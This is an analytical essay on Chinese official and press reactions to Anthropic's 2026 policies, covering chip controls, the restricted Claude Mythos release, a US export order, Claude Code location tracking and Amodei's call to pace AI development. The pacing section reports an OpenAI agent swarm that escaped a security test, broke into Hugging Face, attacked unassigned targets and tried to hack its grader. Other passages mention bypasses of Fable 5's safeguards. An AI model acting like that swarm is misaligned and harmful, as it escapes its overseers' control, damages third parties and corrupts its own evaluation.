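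The argument's age also weakens the simplest version of the charge. Amodei called for blocking adversaries' access to chips in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made cheap Chinese models a threat to American prices and long before the flotation. He has kept to that position under two presidents, one of whom allowed chip sales to China. But Anthropic has sold closed models throughout, so it has had a commercial interest for as long as it has made the argument. The emphasis on winning world markets is newer and looks the most like a business plan.

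Amodei's position on open-weight models is a more direct test of whether he is protecting Anthropic's business interests. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a ban on such models would have helped Claude's sales more quickly than any chip control, but he declined to ask for one. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models as a category and preferred to keep powerful chips out of China and test models rigorously before release. His stated worry was that an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research's *Anthropic*, he rejected the accusation that he wanted a ban "as a means of protecting our business". Critics can answer that chip controls weaken the same competitors by limiting their computing power, and that a rich company would find compulsory tests easier to pass than a small one would. But someone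 who cared only about market share would probably have asked for the ban.

Other evidence could still clarify how far fear of the Chinese Communist Party or profit explains Anthropic's support for chip controls. Fear of the Party would not explain lobbying for rules that also hurt cheap open-weight models from France or the United States, if those rules went further than Anthropic's concerns about biological risks could justify. Profit would be a weaker explanation if Anthropic still wanted the controls after Chinese companies stopped selling AI abroad. Internal messages would be more informative, particularly if they showed whether staff discussed chip controls in terms of security or lost contracts.

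None of these tests would easily detect a sincere belief that is also profitable, and Amodei probably holds such a belief. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets to explain American technology leaders and often miss how deeply those leaders believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Irene Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years: democracy is better than dictatorship and AI will bring enormous power, so democracies must have it first. The attendee was baffled that this was all of it.

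## Exclusion from Claude Mythos and Beijing's conditions for AI talks

On 7 April 2026, five weeks before its paper on export controls, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic had never officially sold Claude in China, but many people there had found ways to use it anyway. Mythos had no public service that they could use in the same way. Chinese banks and hospitals also run much of the software in which Mythos was finding security holes.

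### What Mythos could do and who received it

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Some of this skill came from general improvements rather than deliberate training, which suggests that other companies' models would acquire it too.

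Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave first access to Claude Mythos to organisations that maintain software others depend on, so that they could repair security holes before hackers had similar models. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. It offered them $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this restricted release a departure from the way companies had released closed models until then.

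### From grudging respect to "an exclusive AI club"

Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI", but ChinaTalk found that the technology press covered Mythos with slightly grudging respect and rarely doubted its abilities. A columnist for GeekPark, a site for entrepreneurs, defended the decision to publicize the danger but keep the model private. A security researcher using the name Wen'an joked that half the profession should jump into a river. Wen'an thought Glasswing made sense because it gave big companies time to check their own systems.

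GeekPark's sister publication Founder Park was more suspicious. Its writer imagined Amodei telling companies that evil nations would have the same capability within a year, then offering to protect the companies in an order based on what they paid and what values they held. "Collecting protection money makes money too," the writer added. The article also predicted that once the best models were no longer sold publicly, companies that were behind would not be able to distil them or even learn much about how they worked. Chinese laboratories would then lose distillation, a method that Anthropic says they have relied on heavily.

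Analysts in China for the research firm IDC expected exclusion from Mythos to leave the country's infrastructure exposed for longer and to widen the gap between the Chinese and American security industries. Mythos had found security flaws in open-source programs and operating systems that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use. Glasswing's members could use the model to find and repair such flaws, while Chinese security companies would have to search for them without it.

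They overstated this a little, since repairs to open-source software are public and browser updates reach computers in China too. But no Glasswing member has much reason to examine software that only Chinese organisations use. Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes and target anyone slow to install it. Chinese organisations would therefore get some of Glasswing's benefit, but later than its members and with less warning.

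Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign scholars generally link to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, an article for the website China-US Focus, Li (2026) argued that Mythos had strengthened American technological hegemony, because a model able to penetrate finance, energy and defence systems would give its owners a near-monopoly on digital power. Li wrote that Anthropic had shared the model only with the American and British governments and companies like Amazon and Apple, creating "an exclusive AI club" to protect its lead. Li concluded that China needed its own independent technology and could offer the world a better approach to AI governance.

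Most of Glasswing's first members were American, and they gained an advantage. But Glasswing also left out nearly every company in the United States, which is hard to explain if its purpose was to shut out foreigners. Li also criticised Washington for letting a few companies decide how to use a dangerous technology, but did not suggest who should have had access. That criticism would have been much stronger if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, because the customers would have included hackers.

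### The US government's order of 12 June

Anthropic released two successors on 9 June. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Fable 5 was for general use and passed risky requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 went to trusted partners without some of those safeguards. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

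Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the problem was a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, involving a capability "widely available from other models", according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick may have wanted this. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, he replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the ban meant "we can't have the model out".

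Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members, and its rules exclude Chinese-controlled companies, but the government imposed the June order against Anthropic's wishes. The order changed little for China, which already had no authorised access, but it left a bank in London with no more right to use the models than a bank in Shanghai. Bloomberg's Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*, described the order as another reason for world leaders to panic about their place in the technology race.

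Two weeks later, *China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, published a signed article on the order, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics and called it "both naive and futile" to restrict AI with outdated export controls. They had a point about the method, because forcing a company to cut off Americans to keep out foreigners is very crude. "Futile" is less accurate, because no foreigner could use the models while they were offline.

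By contrast, the scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui, writing for Fudan University, concluded from the order that when a company ties itself to state power, that power may be used against it. By their account, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential* only a day earlier. In it he asked for compulsory outside tests of large models and for government power to block dangerous ones. They thought Anthropic was using such proposals, along with its tough line on China, to repair its relations with the Trump administration. Amodei could reply that he had asked for tests by a qualified third party, and that Lutnick had acted on a claim from another company. But anyone who asks for a government veto has to expect officials to use it badly sometimes.

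Washington later lifted the controls and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The next version, Mythos 5.1, again went only to a few vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access to its most capable models for qualifying security professionals, but kept its ownership rule.

### What Chinese officials feared in August

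Bloomberg reported on 4 August that officials in Beijing were worried about Mythos and similar American models. According to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, they thought such models could serve as offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasted this worry with China's public campaign for cheap, open AI.

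Officials were also preparing possible countermeasures, such as sanctions or adding American AI companies to a restricted list. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that they had no immediate plan to act against Anthropic and would respond only if the United States moved against Chinese companies. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Beijing wanted a fairly warm atmosphere before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September and a "mutually beneficial" approach to the AI talks expected before the visit.

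The sources were anonymous, and a government about to negotiate may leak its worries on purpose. The fear is still reasonable, because any intelligence service would want a model that can find security holes in every major operating system. Neither of the limits Anthropic set in its dispute with the Pentagon would stop American agencies from using Claude to break into Chinese networks. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese state hackers of using Claude for similar spying.

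The officials' question about access for normal purposes has different answers for the two models. The normal use of Mythos is to find security flaws in one's own software, which takes the same skill as finding them in someone else's. No safeguard can reliably distinguish the two, so Anthropic had a good reason to choose its users carefully. Fable 5 was roughly the kind of filtered model that Amodei had once suggested renting to Chinese users, yet Anthropic did not offer it to them either. The June affair gave Anthropic one excuse, since someone had apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But if Anthropic trusted those safeguards enough to sell the model to the general public, it is harder to see why they would be inadequate for a hospital in Chengdu.

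### "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease"

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic. In the English translation by the newsletter Sinocism, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) opened with Amodei's vision of a "stunningly beautiful" world without poverty or most diseases, in which people might live twice as long. It conceded that Claude models held the top three places in leading rankings and that 39 percent of the world's developers used Claude Code. It then asked how a company so sure it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

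Yuyuan Tantian blamed the overreach on Amodei's idealism. It argued that a company with a mission to save the world needs huge amounts of money and data, and can easily persuade itself that a little spying on users does not matter. It called Anthropic a monster raised by the American system, but also wrote that the company truly believes its models are democratic and its safety standards are the world's. It considered this lack of doubt the greatest danger. *Science and Technology Daily* had accused Anthropic of protecting its profits. Yuyuan Tantian instead assumed Amodei was sincere and held that against him, which is a more interesting criticism and closer to what he has written.

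### What Claude Code collected

In July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs, warned that Claude Code contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The database urged users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade.

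Anthropic had already confirmed that it put hidden code in Claude Code to track users' locations, as a defence against distillation, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. It denied that the code was malicious spyware, according to *China Warns Users of 'Security Backdoor Vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). It also told Chow that the people Beijing was warning should not have been using Claude Code.

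That reply does not address the complaint about consent. To find out who was in China, Anthropic had to put the code in authorised customers' copies of the program too, and it did not tell them, so the accusation of hidden data collection is correct. Anthropic could have stated in its terms that the program checks a user's location, as many services do, although this would have made the check easier to evade. "Backdoor" is an exaggeration, because the word usually means a secret way into a computer, and Anthropic has confirmed only that the program sent out location information.

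Yuyuan Tantian left out two facts that would have helped Anthropic. It did not mention distillation, the stated reason for the code. It also did not say that the official warning covered only versions from April to late June and described newer versions as free of the code.

The writers' other allegations are weaker. They cited a developer who noticed in January that Claude Code was contacting a website every few seconds, and who got no real explanation from Anthropic. That was three months before the versions in the official warning, so it was probably a separate matter. Many programs regularly send their makers technical data about how they are running. The developer's log showed frequent contact, but the writers did not establish what Claude Code was sending, so they had no basis for concluding that Anthropic wants to "see everything".

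Yuyuan Tantian also complained about a setting that lets Claude Code act without asking permission. Users have to turn it on, and Anthropic named it "dangerously-skip-permissions", which clearly warns them of the risk. A stronger example is an automatic mode in which the program judges which actions are safe. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that Anthropic introduced this mode in March and made it the default on 14 August. If so, people who never changed their settings gave up some control without choosing to. Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Anthropic's documentation as evidence against the company, but the quoted text describes a protection. The program enforces the permission rules, so no instruction typed to the model can loosen them.

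### Washington's retreat

The writers also blamed the US government for allowing this. They said an early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have given officials access to new models 90 days before release, while the final version allowed 30 days and stressed that participation was voluntary. They attributed the change to Washington's wish to preserve its technological hegemony.

American reporting supports the general claim. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed the order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, then issued a slimmer version that ruled out compulsory licences. This complicates the argument that a democratic lead would allow more time for safety, because Trump gave the lead as a reason to ask less of AI companies.

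However, Yuyuan Tantian's chronology ends just before the order of 12 June. Yuyuan Tantian claimed that nobody had stood in Anthropic's way, less than three months after the Commerce Department had forced the company to take its two best models offline. It also never mentioned Mythos. The June order did not concern users' privacy, so it does not refute the complaint about data collection. But readers could not tell from the post that Washington had treated Anthropic more harshly than any Chinese ministry had.

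Anthropic also had not asked for the weak order that the writers described. Amodei wanted compulsory testing. According to Axios, the White House adviser David Sacks had insisted on avoiding licences because he thought they would let the largest laboratories capture their regulator. The writers portrayed Anthropic as both benefiting from lax rules and buying influence over strict ones. They pointed out that it had spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and had given $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI risks. That money went largely towards seeking more regulation, which would be odd for a company that wanted to avoid it.

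### Who decides what is dangerous

The writers' best argument is about who draws what they call the safety boundary. Anthropic decides which models are too dangerous to sell, and to whom. It lobbies for laws based on similar judgements, and the US government may then bring those laws to talks with Beijing. In Bloomberg's translation, the writers objected that the United States was trying to turn its own safety boundaries into "the default rules for the entire world". China would have had no part in drawing them. The writers added that if one American company defines what is unsafe, its competitors will always be on the unsafe side.

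Yao and Guo's analysis for Fudan University gives better examples of this than the post does. They noted that Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use in the United States. They argued that if he were concerned about human safety everywhere, the ban should cover other countries too. They also thought that compulsory tests would add little work for Anthropic, which already does much of it, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. If Americans described such rules as universal, a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why the weapons rule protected only Americans.

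Mythos is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the company classed its own product as dangerous and gave up sales. Someone also had to decide quickly in April, and no international body could have tested the model and decided for everyone. Anthropic's decision was defensible, but it shows only that the company used its power sensibly once. It does not answer the Chinese objection that a private American company should not have such power over the rest of the world.

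The two countries are also unequally placed to test each other's models. American officials could download DeepSeek's R1, try to break its safeguards and publish the results, but no Chinese agency can do the same with Mythos. Beijing would have to take an American company's word for how dangerous the model is, which Washington would never accept from a Chinese company. Giving a few Chinese government testers supervised access would partly solve this problem, but it would also show Mythos's abilities to the people Anthropic most wants to keep away from it.

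### The two conditions and how official they are

Yuyuan Tantian ended by setting two conditions for the coming AI talks. In May, American officials said they wanted to explore a channel of communication on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian said that by August, Americans were discussing how to get China to agree to limits on models with dangerous capabilities.

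The writers first demanded that all participants jointly distinguish real threats from "mere technological competition". They accepted that governments could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause severe harm, but wanted ordinary research and commerce to be free from secret interference. Second, they wanted the United States to prove that safety rules applied to its own companies before asking China to restrict or disclose anything. They said "substantive" talks could begin only after Washington had investigated those companies, published the purpose and scope of their methods for identifying users, and submitted them to outside audits.

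The first condition is sensible, though vague, and joint testing is a real offer. But a model like Mythos is both a commercial product and a possible weapon, so it may be impossible to separate the two. The second condition is one-sided because Yuyuan Tantian did not promise that Chinese companies would accept the same audits. Still, the principle should not trouble Anthropic much, since Amodei had already asked for compulsory outside audits of frontier models, although he wanted auditors to look for dangerous capabilities and Yuyuan Tantian wanted them to look at data collection.

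Bloomberg's headline attributed the post's conditions to "China", and its report described the account as one that frequently signals official thinking. The first condition probably did reflect official thinking. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, had said that China hoped Washington would distinguish between AI governance and containment, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Chinese ministries had said similar things about trade and technology for years.

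There is less reason to treat the second condition as policy. Xi was due in Washington 25 days later, and nobody could have investigated and audited the American AI industry by then. A government that wanted a warm atmosphere for the visit is unlikely to have made the talks depend on it. Bloomberg reported that officials were still trying to find out what was on the agenda so they could decide whom to send. Ten days after the post, the commerce ministry was still offering to talk. The demand for audits looks more like a prepared reply for Chinese negotiators to use if the Americans asked them to restrict or disclose Chinese models.

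## Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, thirteen days after Yuyuan Tantian demanded outside audits of American AI companies, Amodei published an essay inviting outside inspectors into his own company. In it he proposed a slowdown by AI companies in democracies and eventually an agreement with China. He also asked Washington to hold China's AI industry back, and the official Chinese replies were mostly about that request.

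### Three steps to a slower pace

The essay came at the end of an alarming week for the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. The post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

As recently as January, Amodei had thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would not slow down, as Puel (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had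 escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. In his view, studying 2023 models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that by 2026 models were capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, which he called pacing, companies would continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

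The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

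Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all publicly agreed by that evening. Anthropic, however, had committed only to the evaluators, who would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not slow anyone down.

### The lead as a limit on caution

Amodei wrote that American companies' slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the passage that Chinese writers quoted most, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected Chinese developers to run risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if nothing went wrong, he wrote, a China that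 led in AI could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

Suppose American companies could build a dangerous model in 12 months at full speed and Chinese companies could do it in 18. The Americans could then spend six extra months on safety before China caught up. If tighter controls delayed the Chinese companies by another six months, the Americans would have a year. An agreement that slowed both countries could provide as much time as they were willing to take.

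Amodei wanted to gain time in both ways. He asked for three measures to widen the lead:

1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
2. Crack down on unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries.
3. Strengthen security at AI companies, so that nobody can steal the weights of their models.

He believed that these measures, if carried out well, would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. But he wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, which had by far the most advanced AI of any autocracy. The measures would operate in the meantime, and would protect the United States if China refused to cooperate or cheated. According to Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he warned that China would gain a geopolitical advantage if America restrained itself heavily, expecting China to do the same, and China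 did not. Any agreement would therefore need strict verification. Radio France Internationale reported that he compared the talks he had in mind to the Cold War's strategic arms limitation talks.

The timing is a problem for this plan. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models were only months behind, so under his own rule American companies could not slow down that much. The controls would widen the lead over three to five years, but he expected a swarm to be capable of taking over the internet within a year. The controls might help with later dangers, but they would come too late for much of the danger that prompted the essay.

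Amodei's contrast between careful American companies and reckless Chinese ones is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. The swarm that alarmed him was American, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shultz fairly objected that "carefully preventing" was untrue of the Americans. Shultz also objected that Amodei had no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. This is slightly too strong, since few Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, as Anthropic had pointed out in May.

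### "Cold War playbook"

*Global Times* replied the next day on its social media account with a short commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script", 2026). *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, republished it that afternoon. Foreign news agencies called it an editorial and translated 冷战剧本 as "Cold War playbook".

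The writer joked that the essay looked like a campaign against "involution", a popular Chinese word for exhausting competition that benefits nobody, but said a close reading showed it was full of provisions for containing China. In the writer's account, Amodei wanted to cut off China's supplies first to open up a gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The writer called this a "silent AI Cold War", as translated by Reuters in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026). The writer accepted that fast progress in AI had brought a real danger of losing control of it, and called this a problem for all humanity.

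This is a fairly accurate summary of the order in which Amodei wanted to do things, and he did say he wanted to widen the gap. But the writer was wrong to accuse him of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI, because his third step is an attempt to include it, as the writer had just explained. The writer also counted protecting model weights as containment, but unlike chip controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying chips, better security at Anthropic would only stop people from stealing its models. The writer also didn't mention the outside evaluators, although Yuyuan Tantian had demanded something similar two weeks earlier.

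Some of the Party's opponents read the essay the same way and liked it. The overseas Chinese site Aboluowang, for example, republished the Radio France Internationale report under a headline saying Amodei wanted to finish Beijing off.

The label "tech right" fits Amodei badly. Americans generally use it for Silicon Valley investors and executives who support Trump and oppose regulation, such as David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Amodei had asked for compulsory testing of AI models, and his company had fought the Pentagon in court. In June, the administration's order had kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, by Parekh's count. Sacks responded to the essay by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy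 (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The writer may have arrived at the phrase because Musk, who more or less belongs to the tech right, endorsed the essay. If it only means people who are hawkish about China, it describes Amodei well enough, but it would also describe much of both American parties. It also obscures that the president and the author of the "playbook" disagreed about its main proposal.

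### Which ministry replied

On 14 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance and served nobody's interest, according to ABC News. Guo probably meant American fear of China or American talk of extinction, though his statement was too general to be sure. He is very unlikely to have meant that all fear of AI was invented, because the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster effort to build a system for preventing and managing AI's security risks.

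The commerce ministry may not have replied to the essay at all. Stan reported that the ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and found it strange that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the ministry's statement as a response to the American agencies' advisory on distillation. The dates support the Associated Press, since Xinhua carried the ministry's complaint about technological hegemony on 9 September, a day after the advisory and three days before the essay. *Global Times* then seems to have quoted the remark again in its coverage of Amodei. Unless the ministry repeated itself on 14 September, which no other outlet reported, Stan mistook an old remark for a new one. This would also explain what Stan found strange, since the advisory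 did come from the US government.

Guancha's article on the essay also used an earlier statement. It quoted the foreign ministry's Mao Ning as saying that China firmly opposed distortions and smears, but it gave the date of the remark, the day before Amodei published. The foreign ministry is therefore the only ministry known to have answered the essay, and its answer was two general sentences.

### The experts in Global Times

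*Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese experts for an article that People's Daily Online republished. The reporters counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's rhetoric inappropriate, groundless and hostile. Xiang said Amodei contradicted himself by saying that pacing AI development needs China's cooperation while calling for limits on China's chips, computing power and models, and openly hoping to widen the American lead.

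Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, attributed the proposals partly to competition from Chinese open-source models. *Science and Technology Daily* had made the same charge of commercial motives against Anthropic's May paper, and the charge has the same strengths and weaknesses here.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI in robots) at an institute in Shenzhen, had once worked with Amodei, presumably at Baidu, the Chinese company where Amodei got his first job in AI. Liu thought technology companies had strong short-term reasons to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Liu argued that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", with more political influence, a higher valuation and better protection against new competitors. Liu added that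 the long-term risks should still be taken seriously.

This argument is more interesting than Xiao's because it explains why a company might exaggerate the dangers of its own product. It applies to Amodei's talk of military domination at least as well as to his talk of swarms. But it doesn't explain the swarm itself, because Hugging Face is another company and the attack on it happened.

Three days later the newspaper widened the charge. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had just said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. Johnson and Amodei do both want the United States to stay ahead, but if calls to go faster and slower both count as containment, no American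 policy on the speed of AI could be evidence against the theory. The two policies would also affect China differently. An American slowdown would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up, which is why Leavy called it a gift to them.

### Chinese writers who took the danger seriously

The Chinese discussion of the safety argument was better outside the official replies. Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times* and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, noted that some people in Chinese technology circles agreed with Amodei and saw his plan as a way to protect humanity. Hu respected them and believed that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the danger. But in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu (2026) argued that Amodei was also openly building a cage for Chinese AI.

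Hu took the danger seriously because nearly everyone he knew who used OpenClaw, an AI agent that Chinese users call "the lobster", had installed it on a separate computer so that it could not steal their bank passwords. He thought American companies faced the same kind of risk on a larger scale in their laboratories, and that this had forced Amodei to speak out. Their second problem, he thought, was that Chinese models were only three to six months behind, much cheaper, and spreading through ordinary industry. In his view, a slowdown combined with chip controls would solve both problems.

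Hu mainly argued that rivalry between states is still a stronger force than anything AI can yet do, so one should first ask how Washington would use a slowdown. Amodei expects AI to become the stronger force within a few years. The engineer who answered Amodei's DeepSeek essay had disagreed with him on much the same point.

Hu was less reliable on the facts. He presented Amodei as the leader of the fight against Chinese open-source models and wrote that even Altman had not publicly criticised them. But Amodei had declined in July to support a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI had asked Washington in 2025 to consider banning Chinese models. Hu also dismissed as nonsense the idea that open models might be harder to control. He gave no reason, although anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

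*AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, a column on the technology site DoNews, compares AI to a manual of secret techniques that fighters kill one another over in a martial arts novel by Jin Yong. Wang Chongyang, the greatest of the fighters, wins the manual in a contest and locks it away, forbidding even his own pupils to study it. The columnist thinks the worries about advanced AI are well founded, because the same model could help to cure patients or to build weapons, but argues that Amodei is not qualified to act as a judge as Wang did. Everyone respected Wang's skill and character, he did not make a living by selling the manual, and the rival schools accepted his authority, whereas Amodei sells AI and has named one of the rival schools as the main enemy.

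The objection is about who should be in charge, and someone who accepts everything Amodei says about the danger can still raise it. Embedded evaluators would partly answer it by letting outsiders check Anthropic instead of trusting it. But METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is American, and he did not propose giving a Chinese evaluator the same access.

The financial and technology press mostly reported the warning. Sina (新浪网), in *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), carried a newsletter's long summary under a headline about AI evolving by itself and perhaps taking over the internet. Wallstreetcn covered Amodei's CBS interview at length, including his father's death from hepatitis C and his refusal to support a complete ban on superintelligence. Its article, Long's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, described the third step of the plan as having the government present when companies discuss how fast to release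 products. In Amodei's essay, the third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei may have simplified it for television, so this may not be another of Wallstreetcn's cuts. Either way, readers of the article's outline would not learn that the plan depended on China.

Hu's remark is the best evidence that some people in China agreed with Amodei, because Hu was writing to warn them and had no reason to invent them. None of the evidence shows how many agreed.

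### Asking for cooperation while restricting compute

Xiang's charge of contradiction is the most important Chinese objection. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in New York, put it as a question from Beijing's point of view: if the United States wants China's help with safety but also restricts its access to advanced compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

In its simplest form, the objection is too strong, because rivals often cooperate and compete at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972, while Western countries were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Amodei's comparison is useful to the extent that it shows neither side had to trust the other or stop competing to reach an agreement.

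But the comparison also shows the weakness of his plan. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so both sides could accept limits without agreeing that one would stay behind. Amodei wanted to negotiate with China while widening the gap, and he presented pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". China would be agreeing to slow down while behind, and it would still be unable to buy the chips.

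Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual one. Restrictions used this way are a bargaining tool, but the threat works only if China can avoid them by agreeing to a deal. Amodei has not offered that, even in his November essay.

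Amodei refuses to trade chips for an agreement to slow down because he wants the chip controls for military security as well as for safety. Such an agreement would not remove his fear of an autocracy with better drones, and China might break it after receiving the chips. These are serious concerns, but they leave him with little to offer Beijing except a lower risk of disaster. That could be enough if Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as he does, though in September they evidently did not.

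A larger American lead might also provoke China. Bauschard cited a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The essay argues for a wider lead but doesn't discuss how to reassure China.

Amodei's language probably matters less than his policies, since Chinese and American officials have negotiated after much worse insults. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China could not be expected to negotiate after he had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but conceded that the study was about the public,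 not leaders.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the two countries are cooperating on. Amodei said on CBS that they could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. Neither country would lose its place in the race by signing such a ban or by warning the other about accidents. The objection is strong against a joint limit on the speed of AI development, because that would freeze or change their positions. Amodei told CBS that he did not know whether such a limit was possible, because the military advantage of being ahead was so great, but he thought the countries should try.

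### The summit of 24 September

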